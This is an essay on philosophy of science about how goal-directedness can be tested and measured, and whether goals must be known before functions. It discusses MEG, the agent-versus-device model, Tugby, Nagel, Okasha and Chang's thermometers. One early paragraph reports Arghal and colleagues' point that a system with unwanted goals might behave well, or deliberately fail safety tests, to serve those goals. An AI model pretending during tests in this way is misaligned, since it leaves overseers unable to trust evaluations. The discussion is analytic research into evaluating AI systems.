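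When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It may have treated the key as a second goal, or assumed that keys are needed. On maps with two equally short routes, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs when one route had a key on it and 75.5% when neither did. With about a hundred runs of each kind, that difference could easily be chance.

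An experimenter could test whether the key was a goal by putting it in a dead end and stating in the prompt that it opens nothing. If the model still went out of its way to fetch the key, it would be harder to attribute that to a mistaken belief that the key was useful.

### Beyond the situations tried

A successful test supports a claim about situations like the ones tested. If a wheeled machine has moved toward a light in every test, but has only been run at about 20 °C, then "it seeks light" and "it seeks light below 30 °C" predict the results equally well. More tests at 20 °C can't show which is right. Someone might reasonably prefer the first claim because it is simpler, or because they know that type of light sensor works in the heat, but neither reason comes from the tests.

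The tests on rotated and reflected maps are evidence that the language model's result holds for other maps of the same size and difficulty. They are weaker evidence about much larger maps, where its accuracy would probably fall further, and weaker still about tasks without a map. Arghal and colleagues also cite a proof by Alexis Bellot and colleagues that there are strict limits on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour when the agent's internal picture of the world is inaccurate, or when conditions differ from those the observer has seen.

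Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with unwanted goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, because doing so served those goals. If a more capable system did this, passing many tests would be poor evidence of how it would behave when it no longer had a reason to pretend. Varying the tests helps only if some of them remove that reason, and the tester may not know what it is.

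### Goals as useful predictions

The calculation with the plate and the lamp treats "the machine seeks light" as a claim that could be true or false. Dennett instead considers such claims justified when they help to predict what a thing will do. An observer who makes them takes what he calls the *intentional stance*, treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the *physical stance*, the observer predicts its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics.

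*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three examples to illustrate when it helps to describe a system as having a goal. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because the observer would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since describing its goal takes about as many words as describing its rule. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well just by reacting to the position. A full description of that network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

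They turn the idea into a probability that a system is an "agent", which pursues a goal, and not a "device", which follows a rule linking inputs to outputs. Both start at one half, so that

P(agent) = M(agent)/(M(agent) + M(device))

Each M is the average probability that explanations of that type assign to the observed behaviour. In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one balloon and sometimes makes mistakes. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and what is in the square ahead.

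Suppose the triangle is already moving right and crosses five more empty squares towards the red balloon, and right is the only best move each time. In the simpler version of the calculation, where agents don't switch goals, the first move has a probability of 1/4 under the device explanations. The next four have probabilities of 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8, because each move makes a rule of continuing to the right more likely. The product is 1/56, or about 0.018. Under the agent explanations, there is a 1/4 chance that red is the goal, and if it is, the five moves have probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. Multiplying all six numbers gives 1/24, or about 0.042. The other three goals add very little, so the probability of an agent is about 0.70. It would have been about 0.04 if all four balloons had been directly behind the triangle.

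A clockwork toy pointed at the red balloon would also score 0.70, until somebody moved the balloon and the toy carried straight on.

The score also depends on which goals and rules the observer includes. Orseau and colleagues consider including every rule a computer could follow. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding a program that works out how to reach its goal. This program has a fixed length, so even an endless record of behaviour can favour the agent description only by a limited factor. They suggest the observer could also count the computing time each explanation needs. Whether something is an agent then depends partly on how much the observer can compute, which fits Dennett's view but not the idea that a goal belongs to the system alone.

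### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that doesn't require a list of devices. A system's behaviour is goal-directed with respect to a goal to the extent that the hypothesis that it is pursuing that goal predicts the behaviour well. They call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a single choice, it is the average value of

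ln p − ln(1/n)

Here n is the number of available actions, and p is the probability that the best-fitting model of a goal-seeker gave to the action the system took. The models include goal-seekers at every level of competence, so a system that pursues its goal badly can still score above zero. "Maximum entropy" means that each model's actions are as random as its level of success allows.

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. On average, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is

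0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. With ten such choices the maximum would be 6.9, because more choices give more opportunity to see evidence of the goal. This makes scores from tasks of different sizes hard to compare.

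Moving the cheese is essential here too. A mouse that always turned left would get the maximum score of 0.69 if the cheese were always on the left, but zero if the cheese were there only half the time.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's MEG score is zero for any goal it cannot affect. They also point out that a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69, the same as one that always ran to it. The scores match because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the behaviour would help or hinder the goal by accident. Giving negative scores to results worse than chance would distinguish the two mice.

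When nobody knows the goal, MEG can be calculated for a class of possible goals, and the goal that best predicts the system's behavior determines the score. The score then depends heavily on which goals the class includes. For example, if it includes "being on the left", the mouse that always turns left gets the maximum score again.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how often a pattern of behaviour arises when it is chosen to be nearly the best for random rewards with how often it arises when the behaviour itself is chosen at random. The agent that leaves room A for room B and stays there follows one of four possible patterns, since it can stay or switch in each room, so choosing behaviour at random produces this pattern a quarter of the time. With random rewards, B is worth more than A half the time, and this pattern is then the best.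 The ratio is 0.5/0.25, or 2. An agent that switches rooms at every step gets a ratio of zero, because that pattern is never the best unless the rooms are worth exactly the same.

The ratio can therefore show that behaviour looks goal-directed without identifying the goal. An agent that left B for A and stayed there would also score 2.

### Can anyone measure it objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. They say a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

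Some of the examples concern goals that a system can't affect. If a mouse is looking for cheese and there is none, its searching gets the same score as wandering at random. If both directions lead into a black hole, the experimenter can't distinguish a mouse that wants to reach the black hole from one that doesn't care. These examples show that a single experiment can fail to reveal a goal. Putting some cheese back, or letting the mouse stay where it is, would give the experimenter a difference to measure.

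Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how precisely to state a goal is more serious. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to get hold of it. They ask whether it would chase a new piece that replaced the old one, or still come if it could eat the cheese only later. An experimenter could test both. Some finer distinction will always remain untested, so experiments can never identify the goal completely, but they can rule out some goals.

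They also consider two mice that can watch each other. If one runs away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. This counts against applying the single-mouse measure to crowded situations, but the difficulty of the calculation doesn't make its answer a matter of opinion.

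They argue that looking inside a system doesn't avoid the problem, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then used classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They acknowledge that the type of classifier may explain this result, but doubt it because two different types failed. The result is weak support for the claim that goals are not directly encoded, because researchers can also study a network's activity while it works, as Arghal and colleagues did.

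Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on the list of goals and the model of a goal-seeker. But once an experimenter has specified the cheese, the alternatives and the model, how well the mouse's movements fit is a fact about the mouse. Similarly, a car's speed depends on what one measures it against, but once that is chosen, the observer doesn't determine the speed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings, but they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents.

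### Fact, bias or useful way of talking

Okasha considers three ways to understand talk of goals in biology. Such talk may state objective facts, reflect a human habit of seeing minds everywhere, or be a useful way of thinking that isn't literally true. He reaches different conclusions about different uses of it.

Okasha is most sceptical about the broad class of processes that Nagel and Mayr discussed, which includes the growth of a tadpole, the control of body temperature and the salmon's return to its stream. Knowing how one of these works doesn't explain the others. Psychologists have also found that people tend from a young age to see purposes where there are none, so these processes may belong together only because they strike people in the same way. Okasha thinks the objective view is defensible only if the processes share an internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the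 goal.

Such a bias is a good reason to write down predictions before a test. But the bias doesn't explain why a rat presses a lever less after its food has become unpleasant, or why a hidden disturbance barely moves a cursor that someone is controlling. Those results support claims about particular systems, even if the systems don't form a natural class.

Okasha is more willing to accept that some animals really act on states like beliefs and desires. The piping plover, for example, pretends to have a broken wing and leads predators away from its young, adjusting the display to where the predator is and how it moves. He doubts that any fixed list of behavioural criteria could settle every such case. He adds that if really having such states differs from behaving in every way as if one had them, no experiment could detect the difference.

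Evolutionary biologists also describe a whole organism as trying to survive and reproduce. Okasha thinks this is useful, provided the organism's traits serve a single overall goal. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, allowing the parasite to complete its life cycle. An experimenter who kept putting the ant back on the ground might see it climb again, but would be wrong to conclude that climbing helped the ant survive.

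Other critics doubt that the related idea of agency is useful in biology. *Biological agency* (2025), by DiFrisco and Gawne, examines the claim that all organisms, even those without nervous systems, have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain. They find the claim theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used for human behaviour. Applying it to all life risks suggesting that every organism has hidden self-awareness.

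In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that such bold claims would need strong proof, but thinks DiFrisco and Gawne have chosen too broad a target. A test for a goal doesn't depend on those claims. A researcher can show that a bacterium recovers its course after a disturbance and still expect chemistry to explain how.

Tugby, a realist, thinks goals are real features of the world that can't be reduced to mechanisms, and he treats behaviour only as evidence of them. Nagel thought that explanations in terms of goals and explanations in terms of mechanisms differed mainly in emphasis. The tests can't show which view is right, because both would expect a torpedo to turn when its target ship turns.

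The disagreement matters most when the evidence can't settle what an animal believes or wants. Bennett agrees with Dennett that if nothing settles which of two beliefs an animal has, there is no hidden fact about which one it has. They could still accept that the crying baby wanted milk on the night his parents slept, since how he would have reacted to milk also counts. The bird of prey that wounds its victims is a harder case. If no possible test could distinguish a bird that tries to kill in shadow and fails from one that wants to wound there, Dennett would see no further question about its goal, but a realist could hold that only one description is true.

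## Must functions be known before goals can be identified?

An engineer who finds a strange machine washed up on a beach will probably open it. If it contains a propeller, a rudder, an underwater microphone and an explosive charge, the engineer will conclude that the machine's goal was to hit ships. The engineer reaches that conclusion by knowing what the parts are for, but according to the goal-contribution theory, what a part is for depends on the goal. If people could identify goals only from the functions of parts, they could never identify a first goal.

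### The two premises

Tugby raises this worry himself in order to answer it, and calls the predicament an epistemic circle. It has two premises:

- To know a part's function is to know what it contributes to a goal of the system, so an observer must know the goal before the function.
- To identify the goal, an observer must first know the functions of the system's parts.

If both are true, nobody can know any function or any goal, because each would have to come before the other.

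The premise that goals come first follows from the theory. A mammal's kidneys remove water from the blood, and this counts as their function because it helps keep the blood at about 90% water. An observer who didn't know about that goal could see the kidneys removing water, using up oxygen and adding to the animal's weight, but would have no grounds for calling one of these effects the function and the others by-products.

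Suppes (1980), in his review of Nagel's *Teleology Revisited*, mentions the similar case of chlorophyll, which enables a plant to photosynthesize when it has water, carbon dioxide and sunlight. A chemist could establish this without knowing what photosynthesis does for the plant. On Nagel's view, the chemist would know what chlorophyll does but could not yet call this a function, because a function presupposes that the plant has a goal.

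The premise that functions come first is much weaker. It seems true of the engineer on the beach, but only because the machine no longer runs and nobody can test it. Even there, the engineer recognises a rudder from having seen rudders steer other vessels where people wanted to go. Because the premise is that functions *must* come first, identifying a single goal without them would refute it. An observer could then use that goal to discover some functions, which might help to identify other goals.

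### Tugby's reply

Tugby denies that functions have to come first. Observers can often test for plasticity and persistence while knowing little about a system's mechanism, so they can in principle identify its goal before they know the specific functions of its parts.

In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby defines plasticity and persistence only in terms of causes and outcomes, so an observer can apply both definitions without knowing what anything is for.

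In *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, Nahas and Sachs describe a comparison by the philosopher Fermín Fulda. Physicists explain how a fluid flows by its viscosity, which they can describe using other large-scale properties, such as density, without mentioning molecules. Fulda thinks biologists can treat an organism's agency in the same way, as a feature of how the whole organism behaves.

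The reply has a gap, however, because someone can know a function without knowing the mechanism behind it. A nurse may know that a sealed machine by the bed pumps the patient's blood and have no idea how it works. So although a tester can ignore mechanisms, they may still need to know functions. Whether they do depends on what they have to know to run a test.

### Water in the blood

In Nagel's example of the water in a mammal's blood, the tester can start without knowing that mammals have kidneys. Suppose an animal the size of a person has 5 kilograms of blood, of which 4.5 kilograms (90%) is water. If it drank 1 kilogram of water and all of it stayed in the blood, the share of water would rise to 5.5/6, or 91.7%. If it sweated out 1 kilogram of water from the blood and didn't replace it, the share would fall to 3.5/4, or 87.5%. If blood samples stay close to 90% water in both cases, something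 has opposed the change.

The water might only be soaking into the rest of the body, as it would into a sponge. The experimenter can check by continuing the experiment for longer. An animal that drank 2 extra kilograms a day and kept it all would be 14 kilograms heavier after a week. If neither its weight nor its blood has changed much, the animal is getting rid of the water.

The experimenter may still have named the wrong variable. Extra water raises the share of water in the blood but also dilutes the salts, so the body may be controlling how salty the blood is. A drip of water as salty as the blood can separate the two possibilities, because it adds water without diluting the salts. People excrete this salty water much more slowly than plain water, which suggests that saltiness matters more. The experimenter can make this correction too by changing the situation and watching the result,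 without knowing any functions.

The experimenter needs to ask about the kidneys only now. The animal passes more urine after drinking and less after sweating. If the experimenter stops blood from reaching the kidneys, the extra water stays in the body. The kidneys therefore help keep the water level steady by removing water, which makes removing water one of their functions under the goal-contribution theory. Their weight does not help keep the level steady, so it is a by-product.

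### The thymus

In 1961 the medical researcher Jacques Miller reported the effects of removing the thymus, an organ in the chest, from newborn mice. Many scientists had thought the organ did little, partly because adult animals seemed to manage without it. Miller's mice had unusually few lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, and they accepted skin grafts from other strains, which normal mice would have rejected. Many wasted away and died within a few months. Tugby says the discovery contributed to research on cancer, autoimmune diseases and the rejection of transplanted organs.

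Miller's experiment showed what goes wrong in a mouse without a thymus. He changed a part of the animal, not its situation, and did not test what mice are trying to do. To infer the thymus's function from his results, biologists assumed that staying alive is one of a mouse's goals. Someone who cared only about the skin grafts surviving would have seen the thymus as a nuisance. Later researchers found that most mice raised without germs stayed healthy after the same operation, so infection had probably killed the earlier mice. This made it clearer how the thymus helps a mouse survive.

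The case fits the premise that goals must be known before functions, but not the premise that functions must be known before goals. Nobody had to know what the thymus was for to see that mice look for food, run from cats and heal their wounds. A defender of the circle could reply that biologists knew mice aim to survive only because they already knew what hearts, lungs and teeth were for. But people surely knew that animals struggle to stay alive long before they knew what most of the organs did. Aristotle, for example, thought that the brain cooled the blood, but he had no doubt that animals try to feed themselves.

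### Drawing the boundary

Even a simple test requires some prior knowledge, which might include knowledge of functions. For example, an experimenter might need it to decide what belongs to the system. Nagel's definition includes the parts that causally affect whether the system is in its goal state. An experimenter needs to know only about causes to test whether the muscles belong to the system that regulates the blood. The experimenter can change how much water the muscles release and see whether the blood changes.

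The experimenter can avoid naming parts with words such as "valve" and "sensor", which could mislead because they already describe functions. For example, "the two bean-shaped organs at the back of the abdomen" identifies the kidneys just as well as "the organs that filter the blood".

A more serious difficulty is that Nagel required the goal state to be distinctive of the system. Tugby takes this to mean that a system's identity depends partly on its type of goal. An observer might then have to know the goal to know which system to test. Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* mentions that Nagel himself asked whether anyone can identify the structures of goal-directed systems neutrally.

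An observer can test for goals without first knowing functions if they treat the system's boundary as provisional. An animal's skin or a machine's casing is a reasonable place to start, and the tests may show that the boundary should be wider. Different boundaries can also be right for different questions. Boorse pointed out that when a bird eats insects, it helps to keep itself alive, but arguably it also helps to keep its species going and the number of insects stable. Without knowing beforehand what eating insects is for, an ecologist could test whether birds and insects together keep the number of insects stable by releasing more insects and seeing whether the birds eat enough to bring the number back down.

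### Disturbance or damage?

An experimenter can disturb the wheeled machine by putting a board in front of it, or damage it by cutting a wire to its motor. If the machine misses the charging plate after the wire is cut, we learn little about its goal. It may seem that the experimenter must know what the wire was for to recognise the cut as damage.

The experimenter can repeat an earlier test. If the machine still reaches the plate from its old starting places after the board is removed, the board only disturbed it. If the machine can no longer do what it did before, the experimenter has damaged it, regardless of what the wire was for.

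This doesn't help if the damage happened before the observer arrived. Bedau objects that the test would assign faulty systems the wrong goal, because they are plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state. Suppose a thermostat with a bent strip keeps a room at 15 °C although its dial is set to 20 °C. Opening windows and lighting fires would show that it holds the temperature at 15 °C. That correctly describes what the thermostat does, but most people would say it is failing to keep the room at 20 °C.

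Boorse's account of normal function suggests how an observer could detect the fault without knowing any functions. He holds that the normal function of a type of organ is what such organs typically contribute to survival and reproduction in animals of the same species, sex and age group. An observer can similarly compare a whole system with others of its kind. If forty-nine thermostats of the same make keep their rooms at the temperature on the dial and the fiftieth does not, the fiftieth is probably faulty.

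The comparison goes wrong if most of the examples are faulty. Boorse's critics have raised such cases, and Tugby imagines a pandemic that leaves very few hearts beating, although beating would still be what hearts are for. Boorse answers that we should look at a longer period, which seems to mean anything from two lifetimes to a thousand years. That is vague, but it still relies on how often things happen, not on prior knowledge of functions.

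If there is only one thermostat and it is already faulty, the observer has nothing to compare it with. The observer must then open it, find the bent strip and recognise it as the part that measures the temperature. In this case, the observer has to know the function of a part before identifying the thermostat's goal.

### What the system can sense and do

A prediction about where a system will go depends on what it can detect. Tugby describes a picture of a donkey curling its top lip as if laughing. He assumed the pose was accidental until he learnt that the movement exposes an organ that senses pheromones, chemical signals in the air. Suppose a researcher hides a female donkey behind a solid wall to see whether a male will look for her. The male curls his lip and walks round the wall. If the researcher thought donkeys relied on their eyes, they might conclude that the male had wandered there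 by chance.

Knowing the function of the lip would help, but the researcher only needs to know that something in the air affects where the donkey goes. A fan that blows the air away from him would help to show this, and so would a cloth with the female's smell on it, if he followed it to an empty corner. In such a test, "sensing" need only mean that a change outside the animal affects its behaviour, though the word may sound like it names a function, since a sense organ can fail to do what it is for.

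Finding out what an animal can do is harder. To learn whether the donkey can open a gate, the researcher might put hay behind it. This assumes that the donkey wants hay, so the researcher is using one goal to discover an ability that will later help test for another. If the donkey opens the gate and eats, it probably wants hay and can open gates. If it stands still, it may lack the desire or the ability, and the researcher could offer carrots or watch whether it ever opens gates for other reasons. The researcher can do all this without knowing what the donkey's parts are for.

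### Ordinary conditions

Bedau says the water content of blood stays near 90% "unless there is a breakdown in the system". A qualification like this is hard to avoid, because no system succeeds in all conditions. If "breakdown" means that the kidneys aren't doing what they are for, the claim about the goal depends on a claim about the kidneys' function.

The experimenter can instead list the conditions of the test, such as a resting adult at 20 °C with normal food and up to two extra litres of water a day. A healthy person's kidneys can remove only about a litre of water an hour, so someone who drank much faster than that for several hours would become dangerously ill. The experimenter would find this limit by testing and record it as the edge of the range in which the blood recovers. Nagel's definition treats such limits the same way.

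A list is less useful than a general claim about ordinary conditions, because it doesn't cover situations nobody thought of. But with a list, the experimenter doesn't have to say which conditions were ideal for the dog in the cave, because the experimenter isn't defining a goal and can add to the list after each test.

### Leaving out the marble

A tester who wants to exclude the marble in the bowl may have to look inside the system for independent variables or feedback. Such findings are also knowledge of causes. A mechanic who doesn't yet know that a steam engine's governor is there to control the speed can still find that the valve closes as the governor's arms swing out.

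Identifying goals without knowing functions is harder if Bedau is right that a marble in a bowl has no goal because its return to the bottom benefits nothing. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, and people who use a marble in a bowl to measure how stable a surface is. Both objects move exactly like any other marble in a bowl, but Bedau thinks they are parts of goal-directed systems because their movement benefits the creature or the people.

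An observer could not detect that difference by perturbing the marble. The observer has to know that the organ does the creature some good, which is very close to knowing the organ's function but not quite the same. Bedau holds that water is good for a plant, because a plant can be better or worse off regardless of what anyone else wants. Water also sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. An observer might learn what is good for a creature by seeing it thrive or sicken, and only then ask how its organs contribute.

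Philosophers of biology who take what Nahas and Sachs call the organisational approach exclude the marble in another way. A cannon's barrel channels the energy of the explosion so that the ball flies out, but people have to make and repair the barrel. A living thing uses energy to rebuild the structures that channel its energy, and those structures maintain one another. It therefore aims at its own continuation, and a part's function is what it does to maintain the whole. The marble does nothing to maintain the bowl. The neuroscientist Terrence Deacon, whose account is broadly similar, also excludes candle flames and whirlpools, which he regards as products of their surroundings.

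On this approach, somebody who discovers that an organism has the goal of maintaining itself must also discover that its parts maintain one another, and what each part contributes is its function. The goal and the functions are therefore discovered together, whereas Tugby's reply suggests that the goal comes first. A biologist might find that a cell's membrane falls apart when the cell stops making a certain protein, and that the cell can't make the protein without the membrane. Both findings are about causes, and the biologist can make them before calling anything a function or a goal.

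### How goals and functions can correct each other

When a test does use knowledge of functions, the observer can start with a guess and correct it later, as early users of thermometers had to. *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) studies how scientists learned to judge the accuracy of thermometers without circular reasoning. To read temperature from a column of mercury, they had to know how much mercury expands at each temperature, but to find that out, they needed a thermometer they could trust.

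Thermometers with different liquids disagreed. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of notes on Chang's book, gives the following readings in degrees Celsius.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked those points on each one. Between those points, nothing on the thermometers shows which is right.

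In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without assuming that any thermometer was right. He compared thermometers of the same type with one another. If two gave different readings in the same situation, that type could not be a reliable measure of a single quantity. Air thermometers turned out to be the most consistent. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, this was not a final proof, since Regnault could always have varied something else and eventually had to judge that the agreement was good enough. Chang calls the general process *epistemic iteration*, which the HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct it.

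Fever shows how the same process could work with goals and functions. Suppose a doctor believes that the human body's goal is to stay at 37 °C and that the function of shivering is to help it do so. A patient with an infection is already at 38 °C but is shivering under a blanket. Either the shivering has gone wrong or the body isn't aiming at 37 °C. When the patient's temperature reaches 39 °C, the shivering stops. It starts again if the doctor cools the patient slightly, and the patient sweats if the doctor adds warmth.

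The body is resisting changes in both directions, but around 39 °C. The doctor should therefore conclude that the goal is instead a temperature that rises during an infection, and that the function of shivering is to help the body reach whatever that temperature currently is. The doctor's belief about shivering helped reveal a mistake about the goal, and the doctor then used the new goal to correct that belief. This reasoning isn't circular, because the results of cooling and warming the body didn't depend on either belief.

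Such correction works only if the different tests are testing for the same thing. The NYU notes contrast realists, who think at most one type of thermometer can be correct, with people who think each type defines its own standard of temperature. If each test similarly defined its own kind of goal, no test could show that another was wrong.

Agreement can also mislead, because several tests may share a mistaken assumption. Physicists no longer had to rely on agreement alone once Lord Kelvin used the theory of heat to define a temperature scale that doesn't depend on any particular substance. There is no comparable theory of goals, so revisions like the doctor's depend mostly on how well the results fit together.

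### What happens under other theories of function

The circle depends on the goal-contribution theory, because the premise that goals come first rests on that theory. On the selected-effects theory, a biologist looks for a trait's function in its history. Tugby would say the trait contributed to the goal of survival, but the biologist can count descendants without deciding whether leaving descendants is a goal.

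On that theory, a biologist could identify functions before goals without circularity, by learning from evolutionary history what the kidneys are for and inferring that the body's goal is to regulate its water. But such a history isn't available for a unique machine or a new mutation, and it leaves out useful activities that selection did not favour. Tugby gives the example of sea turtles, which dig holes for their eggs with flippers that probably did not evolve for digging. Boorse accepts that digging has become a normal function of the flippers, but he can say this only because he already takes reproduction to be a goal.

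The causal-role theory isn't circular either, but it faces a possible regress. Someone who explains the heart's function by the function of the circulatory system must then explain that function by something larger, and so on. Cummins saw this problem and avoids it by letting the investigator choose a capacity and take it as given, as immunologists could do with a mouse's capacity to reject grafts, so he never has to identify a goal. The philosophers John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter object to making functions depend on the investigator's interests, since hearts and kidneys would have had the same functions even if nobody had ever taken an interest in them.

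### Other kinds of circle

The epistemic circle is about the order in which people can find things out. It differs from a *circular definition*, which explains each of two words using the other. People might define a parent as someone who has a child and a child as someone who has a parent, but a DNA test can still show who somebody's parents are. With thermometers, the difficulty was in checking the instruments, not in the meaning of a word.

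Tugby's theory defines functions by goals, but Nagel's definition of a goal doesn't mention functions, so combining the two isn't circular. Combining other theories could be circular, for example if someone followed Bedau in explaining a thing's goal by what is good for it, and then explained what is good for it by its natural function. Bedau replies that his view doesn't require that account of the good, and that the details might prevent a circle even if someone combined them. He adds that concepts that depend on each other can still be informative, since people understand "goal" without noticing that it involves value.

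Living things also contain causal loops. The heart supplies the kidneys with blood, and the kidneys keep the blood in a state that the heart can survive. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, make such mutual dependence central to the goals of organisms. Bich later puts more weight on an organism's ability to maintain itself by controlling its internal processes. An investigator can still start by studying one part of either kind of loop. For example, a doctor can study a patient's heart while a dialysis machine does the work of the kidneys.

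In a 1986 paper, the philosopher William Alston used "epistemic circularity" for another problem, in which a source of belief is used to support its own reliability. Suppose someone argues that eyesight is reliable because it has nearly always been right, and checks this by looking. The premises may all be true, and none of them states the conclusion. But anyone who accepts the premises because they looked is already trusting eyesight. Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if eyesight is reliable, though it would not persuade anyone who doubted that eyesight is reliable.

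Tests for goals could be circular in Alston's sense if researchers checked them only against the results of earlier tests of the same kind, or if they trusted people's intuitive judgements about goals and confirmed them by asking the same people again. Showing that an observer can identify goals before functions would not solve either problem. To check a test independently, researchers need cases where somebody knows the goal by other means. Powers, for example, asked a person to choose one cursor and then worked out from the movements which one it was.
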